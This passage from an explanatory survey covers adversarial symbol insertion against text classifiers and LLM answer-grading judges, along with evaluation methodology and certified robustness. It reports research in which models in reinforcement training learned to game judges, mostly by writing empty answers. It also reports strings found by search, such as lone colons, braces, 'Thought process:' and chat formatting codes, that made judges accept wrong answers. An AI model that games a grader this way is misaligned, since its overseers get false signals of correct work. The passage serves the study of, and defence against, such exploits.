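The added examples explain only part of the improvement. Another judge, which started from the same 7-billion-parameter model and trained on the 160,000 graded answers alone, had an average rate of 1.1%, compared with 12.6% for the model before that training. The comparison isn't entirely fair, because the trained judges used a different prompt. The added examples seem to have helped mainly in the worst cases. On NaturalReasoning, they reduced the rate for a colon from 11.0% to 2.9%, even though none of them was an answer made only of punctuation.

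Adversarial training helped classifiers much less against punctuation inside words, where each word and position produces different fragments. Training judges to reject answers without content is easier, because a judge that learns to check whether an answer is present should reject all of them.

### Strings found by search

A hand-picked list of ten answers can miss a judge's worst weaknesses, so Li and colleagues automated the search. Their program uses the judge's own predictions to propose short strings that might plausibly appear in an answer, then checks which of them turn a "No" into a "Yes". Li and colleagues wanted strings that a model in training might write by itself, so the program favours likely text over random characters.

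They tested six general-purpose judges on four of the five benchmarks, leaving out NaturalReasoning. The false positive rate was above 90% in 22 of the 24 combinations of judge and benchmark when the string was the whole answer. Zhao and colleagues' ten answers, scored the same way, averaged between 54% and 72% on three of the benchmarks and 97% on GSM8K.

Both sets of figures count a question as a false positive if any string on the list fools the judge. The discovered lists are much longer than ten, so they have many more chances. Llama-3.3-70B on MATH shows how much this matters:

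| Strings tried on each question | Questions on which at least one worked |
|---|---|
| The best one | 32.7% |
| The best 10 | 61.5% |
| The best 70 | 71.0% |
| All 936 | 99.9% |
| Zhao and colleagues' 10 | 68.0% |

On this benchmark, the ten hand-picked answers fooled the judge slightly more often than the ten best discovered ones. The search did better overall because it found hundreds more strings, each of which worked on some questions that the others missed. Trying every way to insert a punctuation mark into a text had succeeded for a similar reason. The median discovered string fooled a judge 30% of the time by itself, which is much lower than 90% but still a serious error rate for one short string.

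Li and colleagues also measured how successful strings changed the judge's final vector. In Qwen2.5-7B, the average change had a cosine of about 0.18 with the direction from "No" to "Yes". Random directions in a space of that size typically give values within 0.02 of zero. This shift towards "Yes" resembles the effect of a symbol that carries label information. However, they measured only strings that had worked, and a string can hardly change the verdict without moving the vector somewhat towards "Yes". They acknowledge that the measurement describes these strings but doesn't show why they work.

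### Replacing an answer and adding to one

Using a string as the whole answer is a worst case. A student or model would more likely try to get credit for a wrong solution by adding something to it. Li and colleagues tested this by putting a wrong answer into a short sentence, such as "Therefore, 12.", and appending one discovered string. Without the string, the judges accepted at most 2% of these answers.

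The table compares the two tests, with rates averaged over the four benchmarks. As before, a question counts if any string on the list worked.

| Judge | String replaces the answer | String follows a wrong answer |
|---|---|---|
| Omni-Judge | 86.3% | 58.1% |
| Llama-3.2-3B | 90.6% | 27.5% |
| Qwen3-30B | 100% | 23.0% |
| Qwen3-4B | 100% | 8.0% |
| Gemma-3-4B | 99.8% | 8.0% |
| Qwen2.5-7B | 94.6% | 3.5% |
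| Master-RM, 7B | 5.8% | 0% |

Some of the drop may come from the appending test's shorter lists of strings, but even those had hundreds of entries. The simplest explanation for the rest is that a wrong answer is evidence for "No", which a few extra tokens rarely outweigh. Qwen2.5-7B detects a wrong answer almost every time, though it often fails to detect a missing one. Li and colleagues call the replacement figures an upper bound, and Gupta and Joshi treat them as one.

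The appending test is closer to padding a film review, because it leaves every word of the wrong answer intact and doesn't change the correct verdict. Omni-Judge, a mathematics grader built on Llama-3, still accepted 58.1% of wrong answers in this test. Large language models are therefore not immune to added strings, though many of these strings contain words or formatting codes as well as punctuation.

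Even here, the evidence that the strings carry label information is incomplete. The researchers appended strings only to wrong answers, so it is unclear whether the same strings would also raise the margins of correct ones. Dilution could also explain some of the errors, because several judges tend to accept an empty answer and extra tokens may move the margin towards that verdict. Appending harmless filler of the same length would test this.

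### Why filtering helped one judge and not another

An obvious defence is to remove suspicious strings from an answer before the judge reads it. To find out how much of the problem this could address, Li and colleagues deleted entries from their list of attacks. They removed every string that contained a formatting code, a label such as "assistant", a phrase such as "reference answer" or a verdict such as "yes". Then they ran the replacement test again with the strings that remained:

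| Judge | All strings | After filtering |
|---|---|---|
| Omni-Judge | 30.4% | 1.4% |
| Qwen3-30B | 98.3% | 94.5% |

These strings all came from searches on other model families, which is why Omni-Judge starts at 30.4% rather than the 86.3% in the earlier table.

Omni-Judge was vulnerable mainly to pieces of formatting, such as the special codes that chat software uses to separate the user's turns from the model's, and the headings that mark where the reference answer begins in a prompt. Few other strings could fool it. When such a code appears inside a response, a judge may treat it as part of the prompt's structure.

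Qwen3-30B also accepted ordinary text. The word "Okay" followed by a comma made it accept 85% of wrong responses on MATH and 87% on GSM8K. No filter can delete every harmless word that might open an answer. When the researchers stripped special codes and irregular spacing from the strings instead of removing the strings from the list, this judge's acceptance rate rose from 96% to 97%.

The filter was also stricter than a real one could be, because it excluded ordinary words such as "answer" that many correct solutions contain. An operator could safely remove chat codes, which should protect a judge like Omni-Judge, but a judge like Qwen3-30B needs further training.

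### Training against the discovered strings

Li and colleagues trained each judge on 10,000 examples. Half were correct answers in untidy formats, and the other half included discovered strings, ordinary wrong answers and solutions containing a string. On strings from other model families, the false positive rate of Qwen3-30B fell from 98.3% to 0.4%, but that of Omni-Judge rose slightly, from 30.4% to 32.3%.

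Omni-Judge's training strings were mostly of two types, so the judge saw little of the rest. The researchers sorted the strings into nine types and tried different selections:

| Strings used in training Omni-Judge | False positive rate on unseen strings | Correct answers accepted |
|---|---|---|
| 5, each of a different type | 1.3% | 83.5% |
| 10, covering all nine types | 4.0% | 100% |
| The 10 most effective | 98.2% | 100% |
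| 50, mostly of two types | 99.9% | 100% |
| All 265, as they came | 32.3% | 100% |
| All 265, with equal exposure to each type | 10.0% | 100% |

Variety mattered more than the number or strength of the strings. Training the judge on the ten most effective strings made it far worse. The researchers trained the judge only once for each of the smaller selections, so the exact order of the rows may be partly due to chance. But a developer who tested the repaired judge only on strings like those in the training set would have missed the failure, because its rate on those was 1.3%.

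A new search on two other models produced 3,954 strings that the first search had missed. The repaired Qwen3-30B had a rate of 10.3% on these strings, and the better version of Omni-Judge had a rate of 12.3%. The repair is worthwhile but less complete than the 0.4% figure suggests.

### What a model in training discovers

These rates don't measure how often a model would come up with such an answer by itself. Li and colleagues tested this by training a small model, Qwen2.5-0.5B, on MATH problems without showing it any of the strings. Qwen3-30B was the judge. In five of ten runs, the judge accepted at least 200 wrong answers out of 8,000. With the repaired judge, this happened in none of the ten runs, and the average number of wrong answers accepted fell from 655 to 42. On GSM8K, the number of such runs fell from three to none.

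Across both benchmarks, 88% of the errors with the unrepaired judge were empty answers. The model in training had learned to write nothing, which fits the comparison between the colon and the blank space. The repair also reduced these errors from 11,594 to 74.

Lyu, Zhao and Qin (2026), in *Which Loopholes Get Found?*, explain which flaw a model exploits first. A model can learn a trick only if it sometimes writes the answer and the judge sometimes accepts it. They call the product of these two rates the exposure:

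exposure = share of answers that use the trick × share of those the judge accepts

Suppose 3% of a model's answers are a lone brace, and the judge accepts half of them. Another 1% are "Thought process:", and the judge accepts 90% of those. Multiplying the rates gives exposures of 1.5% and 0.9%, so the brace should win even though the judge is easier to fool with "Thought process:".

To test this, Lyu and colleagues first taught Qwen2.5-1.5B to write 14 kinds of contentless or deceptive answer at various low rates. In all 12 of the main runs where the model learned to exploit the judge, the first trick to take hold was the one with the highest exposure. That trick was also the one the judge accepted most often in only six of those runs. Before this preparation, such answers made up 19 of 174,760, and three control runs without the preparation showed no exploitation. A symbol that a judge accepts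 77% of the time may therefore do no harm in training if the model never writes it. It remains a problem when people write the answers, because they can type a colon on purpose.

The same study shows how much the acceptance rate depends on the set-up. Qwen2.5-7B accepted "Thought process:" for 86% of Lyu and colleagues' problems, but at most 24% on any benchmark in Zhao and colleagues' tests, which used a different prompt and other questions.

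### Judges released in 2026

Apart from Claude 4, the general-purpose judges in Zhao and colleagues' tests date from 2024, and the tests of added strings use models released in 2025 or earlier. Lyu and colleagues tested two newer models, both released by Alibaba in 2026, using 471 mathematics problems. They used one fixed string for each of the 14 kinds of answer, and the string for punctuation was an opening brace.

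Qwen3.6-35B accepted almost nothing but the brace, which was enough to meet the researchers' requirement of about one acceptance in ten. Qwen3.8-27B never accepted the brace. Its only errors were accepting "Thought process:" for 1.5% of the problems and "True" for 0.4%.

Both results are much better than those for the older general-purpose judges, but a specialized judge can also do well. xVerify, a judge with 0.5 billion parameters built specifically to compare answers, accepted each of the 14 strings for at most 0.4% of the problems. Gupta and Joshi likewise report that verifiers trained to classify answers resist these simple tricks, while those that write an assessment are often fooled.

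Qwen3.6-35B accepted the brace but rejected nearly everything else, including "Thought process:". A judge that generally failed to notice missing answers would not be so selective. Braces are common in mathematical notation, so the judge may treat a stray one as part of a formula, but nobody has tested this.

No one appears to have published tests of punctuation-only answers on the leading commercial models of 2026. Appending symbols to wrong answers would be a more realistic test, but no one seems to have tried that on a judge released that year either.

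## What symbol insertion means for evaluating text models

Some automated judges that agreed closely with human graders still accepted a lone colon as a correct answer. BERT labelled 84% of film reviews correctly, but only 17% after an attack with hyphens and apostrophes. Testing on ordinary text does little to reveal such failures, and the checks that experimenters usually add also have weaknesses.

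### Accuracy on ordinary text

Suppose 40 of 10,000 test reviews contain a tilde, and 24 of those 40 are positive. One classifier ignores tildes and gets 36 of the 40 right. Another labels every review containing a tilde as positive and gets 24 right. If the two agree on all the other reviews, their accuracies differ by 0.12 percentage points. The standard error of an accuracy near 90% on 10,000 reviews is 0.3 points, so the difference would look like noise. But if someone added a tilde to every review, the second classifier would label them all positive, and its accuracy would fall to 50% on a balanced test set.

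A classifier that relies on a symbol can even score higher on an ordinary test. If 38 of the 40 reviews were positive, the second classifier would beat the first. Test texts usually come from the same source as the training texts, so a misleading correlation that the classifier learned in training will probably raise its test score.

Evaluators can measure a symbol's effect on a text model by running the test twice, once on the original texts and once with the symbol added to each. This doubles the computing time but needs no new labels, as long as the symbol doesn't change the correct labels. Experimenters often use a semantic similarity score to show that it doesn't.

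### Whether the similarity score registers punctuation

Formento and colleagues' reviews with hyphens and apostrophes got a perfect score of 1.00 from the Universal Sentence Encoder. If the encoder drops those marks before it computes the score, the score doesn't measure how much the text changed.

*Universal Sentence Encoder* (Cer, Yang and colleagues, 2018) describes the input as lowercased text, split by the rules of the Penn Treebank, a collection of parsed English. Those rules normally keep punctuation marks as tokens, and the paper doesn't mention dropping them.

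In the forum thread *What exactly is considered as OOV for the Universal Sentence Encoder*, Modi (2019) asked how the released large version handles words outside its vocabulary. Cer replied that about 200,000 common words have their own entries and that a hash function assigns every other word to one of 400,000 shared entries. If the apostrophe stayed in "withou't", the string would probably get a vector unrelated to the one for "without", and the similarity score should fall.

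Judging by the scores, this probably didn't happen. Formento and colleagues report scores of 0.87 to 0.90 for DeepWordBug's letter changes, which also produce unknown words, but 0.96 to 1.00 for inserted punctuation. The scores would probably be similar if both kinds of broken word had reached the encoder. The simplest explanation for a score of 1.00 on every sample is that the software removed hyphens and apostrophes and rejoined the words.

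This is an inference and may not apply to every version of the encoder. In TextAttack's source code, the *universal sentence encoder* constraint loads the third release of the standard model by default, or the fifth release of the large one on request, whereas Modi had asked about the third release of the large model. An experimenter can test any version by encoding a sentence with "without" and the same sentence with "withou't". If the vectors are identical, the apostrophe does not affect the score.

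If the similarity measure ignores punctuation, a minimum similarity of 0.8 won't reject a review no matter how many apostrophes are added, while TextFooler's synonyms still have to pass it. Using the same threshold for both attacks would then favor punctuation. The evidence that the altered reviews kept their sentiment would have to come from the human readers, who labelled 98% of them correctly.

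Even an encoder that receives the marks may hardly respond to them. Karami and colleagues suspected that BERT doesn't distinguish between punctuation marks, and tested this by replacing them at random and comparing the sentence vectors. But hyphens inside words did much less damage to BERT than commas, so BERT must distinguish between those two, at least in that setting.

### Similarity thresholds and human judgement

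The similarity score is also unreliable when words change. *Text Corpora as Concept Fields* (2026) gives an example with SONAR, another sentence encoder. Changing "may be available" to "may very well be available" in a long sentence about grants gave a similarity of 0.96. Negating one of the sentences gave a higher similarity, 0.98, although it reversed the meaning.

Morris, Lifland and colleagues (2020) compared such scores with human judgement in *Reevaluating Adversarial Examples in Natural Language*. They argue that earlier studies were wrong to ask people whether sentences were "similar", because two sentences can be similar even if they differ by one word that reverses the meaning. They instead asked people whether the changes preserved the meaning, on a scale from 1 (strongly disagree) to 5 (strongly agree), and set 4 as the minimum acceptable average for an attack. TextFooler averaged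 3.28, and GeneticAttack, which evolves a population of altered texts, averaged 2.70.

Formento and colleagues used the older wording, so their perfect human similarity rating is weaker evidence than the reviewers' labels.

Morris and colleagues then looked for thresholds that matched people's answers. They settled on a cosine similarity of at least 0.9 between a word and its replacement, and at least 0.98 between the sentences. They also made the attack pass a grammar checker. These are the results for TextFooler against BERT, before and after the change:

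| Texts | Meaning preserved (1 to 5), before | After | Attack success, before | After |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| IMDB | 3.41 | 4.06 | 85.0% | 13.9% |
| Yelp | 3.05 | 3.94 | 93.2% | 5.3% |
| MR | 3.37 | 4.18 | 86.6% | 10.6% |
| SNLI | – | – | 94.5% | 7.2% |
| MNLI | – | – | 95.1% | 14.8% |

Most of BERT's apparent weakness to synonyms therefore depended on replacements that people wouldn't accept as synonyms. BERT may still be vulnerable to better paraphrases, which this attack couldn't produce.

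The same fix would work less well for symbols. Removing the sentence threshold raised success on the short film reviews (MR) from 10.6% to 28.7%. Removing the word threshold instead raised it to 52.9%, and removing only the grammar checker raised it to 11.6%. The word threshold therefore had the largest effect, but it has nothing to compare when someone types a tilde between two words. That leaves the grammar checker and a sentence score that may not change when the tilde is added.

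Later work casts doubt on the sentence threshold even for word substitutions. *Are Synonym Substitution Attacks Really Synonym Substitution Attacks?* (2022) found that no threshold on the Universal Sentence Encoder's score separated valid replacements from invalid ones well. Scores were much higher when the encoder compared whole sentences instead of a 15-word window around the change, because the unchanged words dominate a long text. Some attacks also compare each new version with the previous one instead of the original. With a threshold of 0.98, each step can rotate the sentence vector by up to 11.5 degrees, so five steps could lower the similarity to the original to 0.54.

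*Preserving Semantics in Textual Adversarial Attacks* (2022) traces part of the problem to training. The usual encoders learn mainly from unlabelled text, where antonyms such as "good" and "bad" appear in similar contexts. *The Daunting Dilemma with Sentence Encoders* (2023) compared five encoders and found the Universal Sentence Encoder second best at distinguishing paraphrases from other sentence pairs on two datasets. But encoders had trouble when sentences with different meanings shared most of their words, and a text with an added symbol shares all of its words with the original.

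Automatic scores can be too harsh as well as too lenient. *Robustness Tests for Automatic Machine Translation Metrics with Adversarial Attacks* (2023) found that three translation-quality metrics seemed insensitive to character-level changes. But the metrics' scores for altered translations fell significantly more than human ratings did in 25 of 36 comparisons across all the attacks.

Even the formula varies. TextAttack's default is angular similarity, which Cer and colleagues found works better on average than the raw cosine:

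angular similarity = 1 − angle / 180°

A minimum similarity of 0.9 allows an angle of up to 18 degrees under this formula, but about 26 degrees if the number is a cosine. A threshold is hard to interpret unless the experimenter names the formula and the encoder.

*CDAE* (2026) notes that raw cosines can also mislead when comparing encoders, because some encoders place all sentences closer together than others do. It adds a retrieval test, which checks whether an altered sentence is closer to its own original than to any other sentence in the collection. This corrects for differences in scale, but an encoder that deletes punctuation would get a perfect retrieval score too.

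### Symbols in the test prompt

A symbol can also change a test result without changing any of the texts being tested. Language-model benchmarks often put a few solved examples before each question, and the experimenter must choose a delimiter to separate them. *A single character can make or break your LLM evals* (Su, Zhang and colleagues, 2025) tried 30 delimiters while keeping the examples and questions the same: the newline, plus 29 punctuation marks and other symbols.

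These are the results on the multiple-choice exam MMLU:

| Model | Best delimiter | Worst delimiter | Spread (points) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.1-8B | 52.0% (newline) | 33.7% (&) | 18.3 |
| Qwen2.5-7B | 65.0% (!) | 41.5% (#) | 23.5 |
| Gemma-2-9B | 60.2% (!) | 30.8% (?) | 29.4 |
| Llama-3.1-70B | 80.2% (!) | 64.2% (closing parenthesis) | 16.1 |
| GPT-4o | 78.6% (@) | 33.0% (?) | 45.6 |

The largest spread, GPT-4o's, needs some caution because it depends heavily on the question mark. Without that symbol, the spread is 29.7 points. The researchers also scored GPT-4o differently because they couldn't get its probabilities for the answer options. Instead, a program extracted a letter from each written reply. They had already replaced one extraction rule because it misread replies, and some of the remaining losses may be answers that the new rule missed.

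The effect also varies between benchmarks. Qwen2.5-7B's scores varied by 23.5 points on MMLU but only 1.8 on ARC-Challenge, a set of school science questions. Llama-3.1-70B's scores varied by 2.6 points on ARC-Challenge and 40.0 on CommonsenseQA, which tests everyday knowledge. All five models date from 2024, so the effects may differ in size for current models.

Su and colleagues write that changing the delimiter can put any model in the lead. Their detailed MMLU results for the three smaller models support a weaker claim. When all three use the same delimiter, Qwen leads with 25 of the 30 delimiters, Gemma leads with the other five, and Llama never leads. Llama can lead only if the models get different delimiters, for example a newline for Llama and "#" for the other two. The choice of a shared delimiter can still change how Gemma and Qwen rank, since Gemma scores almost eight points above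 Qwen with "#" and about five points below it with "!".

To look for a cause, the researchers used a simpler task, finding a key in a list and returning its value. Llama-3.1-8B's accuracy ranged from 0% to 95% depending on the delimiter. With newlines instead of spaces, the correct key's attention score was 25% higher relative to the other keys. They conclude that a good delimiter steers attention towards the relevant part of the prompt. However, they computed the score by feature ablation, which removes part of the input and measures how the output changes. The score shows that the model's answer depended more on the correct key, but it doesn't measure attention weights.

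They also tried naming the delimiter at the start of the prompt, which raised the average score in all nine combinations of model and benchmark. The effect on the spread was mixed, as their detailed results show:

| Model and benchmark | Average, unnamed | Average, named | Spread, unnamed | Spread, named |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-7B, MMLU | 49.7% | 63.9% | 23.5 | 15.7 |
| Llama-3.1-8B, MMLU | 39.8% | 42.7% | 18.3 | 17.5 |
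| Llama-3.1-70B, MMLU | 73.7% | 76.5% | 16.1 | 16.5 |
| Llama-3.1-8B, CommonsenseQA | 29.9% | 57.8% | 29.1 | 46.4 |
| Llama-3.1-70B, CommonsenseQA | 52.2% | 77.8% | 40.0 | 17.9 |

Naming the delimiter is therefore a good way to get better answers, but the choice of delimiter still matters. An evaluator could test a model with several delimiters and report the range of results along with the average.

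These results differ from an attack on a classifier because the person running the test chooses the delimiter, which someone submitting a text usually can't do. The results also don't show whether a delimiter carries information about a particular label. It might make a model favour option A whatever the question, or it might make all of the model's answers less accurate. Distinguishing these effects would require counting how often the model chose each letter.

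### Luck when testing many symbols

Anyone who tries 30 symbols will find that some do better than others, even if none has any real effect. Suppose a model has a true accuracy of 70%, and the experimenter tests each symbol on a different random set of n questions. The standard error of each result is

√(0.7 × 0.3 / n)

With 500 questions, the standard error is 2.05 points. The gap between the highest and lowest of 30 independent results averages about 4.1 standard errors, so chance alone would produce a spread of about 8.4 points. With about 14,000 questions, roughly the size of MMLU, the spread would be about 1.6 points. The spreads of 16 points and more on MMLU are far too large to be explained by chance.

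Experimenters normally use the same questions for every symbol, which changes the calculation. A hard set of questions then lowers all 30 scores together, so it doesn't widen the gap between them. Only questions whose answers change from right to wrong, or the reverse, can separate two symbols. Let b be the share of questions that the model gets right only with the first symbol, and c the share it gets right only with the second:

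difference in accuracy = b − c

standard error of the difference = √((b + c − (b − c)²) / n)

If b and c are both 2%, the standard error on 500 questions is 0.9 points, compared with 2.9 points if two separate sets of questions were used. If the symbols never changed an answer, all 30 scores would be identical.

Qwen2.5-7B's results on ARC-Challenge illustrate this. The test has 1,172 questions, so 30 separate samples of that size would give scores with a standard deviation of about 1.5 points and a spread of about 6. Su and colleagues report a standard deviation of 0.44 points and a spread of 1.8. They used the same questions each time, so a spread below 6 points doesn't show that the delimiter had no effect.

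If an experimenter tests 30 symbols on the same questions and picks the one with the largest effect, part of that effect will usually be specific to those questions. Testing 30 ineffective symbols at the 5% level gives a 79% chance of at least one false alarm if the tests are independent. Using a stricter level for each test (0.05 / 30, or about 0.17%) limits that chance to at most 5%. To estimate the effect's size, the experimenter should choose the symbol using half of the questions and measure its effect on the other half.

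### Guarantees against untested symbols

A classifier that passes a test with 30 symbols may still fail on a symbol that wasn't tested. Nobody can test every insertion, because Unicode has too many characters and an attacker can combine them in too many ways. Certified robustness replaces testing with a proof that no change within a stated limit can alter the prediction. For insertions, the natural limit is on edit distance, the smallest number of insertions, deletions and replacements that turns one text into another.

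One family of methods deletes parts of the text at random. *CERT-ED* (2024) applies the idea to text classification. With words as the units, it works as follows:

1. Make many copies of the text, deleting each word with probability p.
2. Classify every copy.
3. Return the most common label. Call its share of the copies μ.

Suppose an attacker adds r symbols, each separated by spaces. With probability pʳ, the random deletion removes all of them, and what remains has the same distribution as copies of the original text. The label's share after the attack is therefore at least pʳ × μ, whatever the symbols are and wherever they stand. If this is above one half, the label can't change:

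pʳ × μ > 1/2

A higher deletion rate protects against more symbols but leaves the classifier less to read:

| p | Words left of 20 | Words left of 215 | Symbols covered if μ = 0.98 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.60 | 8 | 86 | 1 |
| 0.80 | 4 | 43 | 3 |
| 0.90 | 2 | 22 | 6 |
| 0.95 | 1 | 11 | 13 |

The method suits long texts better, because few classifiers would give the same label to 98% of the copies of a short review if each copy had only two words left. Covering fifty tildes separated by spaces would require p to be above 0.986, which leaves three words of a 215-word review.

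Changing a word with an apostrophe counts as one replacement. The corresponding condition is pʳ > 1.5 − μ, which also holds for six changes when p is 0.90 and μ is 0.98.

The guarantee isn't quite absolute, because the classifier can only estimate μ from a sample. If 1,000 copies all get the same label, one can be 99% confident that μ is at least 0.995. At the speeds Roitman gives for specialised models, running the 1,000 copies one after another would take 10 to 70 seconds, though a computer can process many at once.

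*Certified Robustness Under Bounded Levenshtein Distance* (2025) presents a method for convolutional networks that needs less computation. The method calculates the most that a single character edit could change the margin between the scores. If no edit can move the margin by more than L, then k edits can't change the label of a text whose margin is further than k × L from zero. This takes one run of the classifier, but it requires a network trained to keep L small, and the proof covers only that kind of network.

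Morris and colleagues also mention a 2019 method that uses interval bound propagation, which calculates the range of values each layer could produce under all permitted edits. That method was designed for edits that replace symbols.

All these guarantees show that a prediction is stable, but a stable prediction can still be wrong. The useful figure is therefore certified accuracy, the share of texts that are both correctly labelled and covered by the proof. Edit distance also counts inserting a tilde the same as inserting the word "not". A classifier certified for one added word must keep its label when someone inserts "not", even where a careful reader would change the label.

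If inserted symbols are the only concern, cleaning the text gives a simpler guarantee. If a program deletes everything except letters, digits and single spaces, the classifier receives the same input however many tildes someone adds between words. This takes no extra runs and covers symbols nobody has thought of. It reduces accuracy somewhat where punctuation is useful, and it doesn't prevent manipulation with look-alike letters or spaces inside words.

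### What a sound report contains

A report on a symbol should give the number of flips in each direction, along with the average change in the margin for each class. In this invented example, the classifier starts with 450 correct labels in each class:

| Input | Positive to negative | Negative to positive |
|---|---|---|
| Tested symbol, raw text | 60 | 5 |
| Average of 19 random symbols, raw text | 21 | 19 |
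| Tested symbol, cleaned text | 0 | 0 |

The tested symbol causes 65 errors across positive and negative reviews combined, while the random symbols cause 40, which suggests only that the tested symbol does more damage. Separate counts for positive and negative reviews suggest that it pushes the classifier towards "negative", because it flips more positive reviews than the random symbols do and fewer negative ones. The margins can then show whether this push is real.

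The random symbols should go in the same place as the symbol being tested and add the same number of tokens. They also provide a simple test of significance. With 19 random symbols, a tested symbol that is no different from them has a 1 in 20 chance of producing the largest push, provided the experimenter chose it in advance. If the experimenter found the symbol by searching, this comparison needs texts that were not used in the search.

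Tests on raw text show how the model itself responds to inserted symbols, while tests on cleaned text show what an attacker could achieve against the whole system. An evaluation report should describe the cleaning and give the tokenizer version. For a language model, it should also include the full prompt with its delimiters.

People need to check separately whether the label still applies and whether the change is visible. To check the label, one group of readers can classify the original texts, a second can classify the altered texts, and a third can compare the two versions and judge whether the change preserves the meaning.

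To test whether changes are noticeable, Morris and colleagues propose showing people a shuffled mix of original and altered texts and asking which ones a computer has changed. Guessing on an even mix would be right 50% of the time. With short reviews altered by TextFooler, people were right 69.2% of the time, and 58.8% of the time after the researchers tightened TextFooler's constraints. If the changes involve hidden characters, the people tested should view the texts in the same software as the moderators or customers who will see them.
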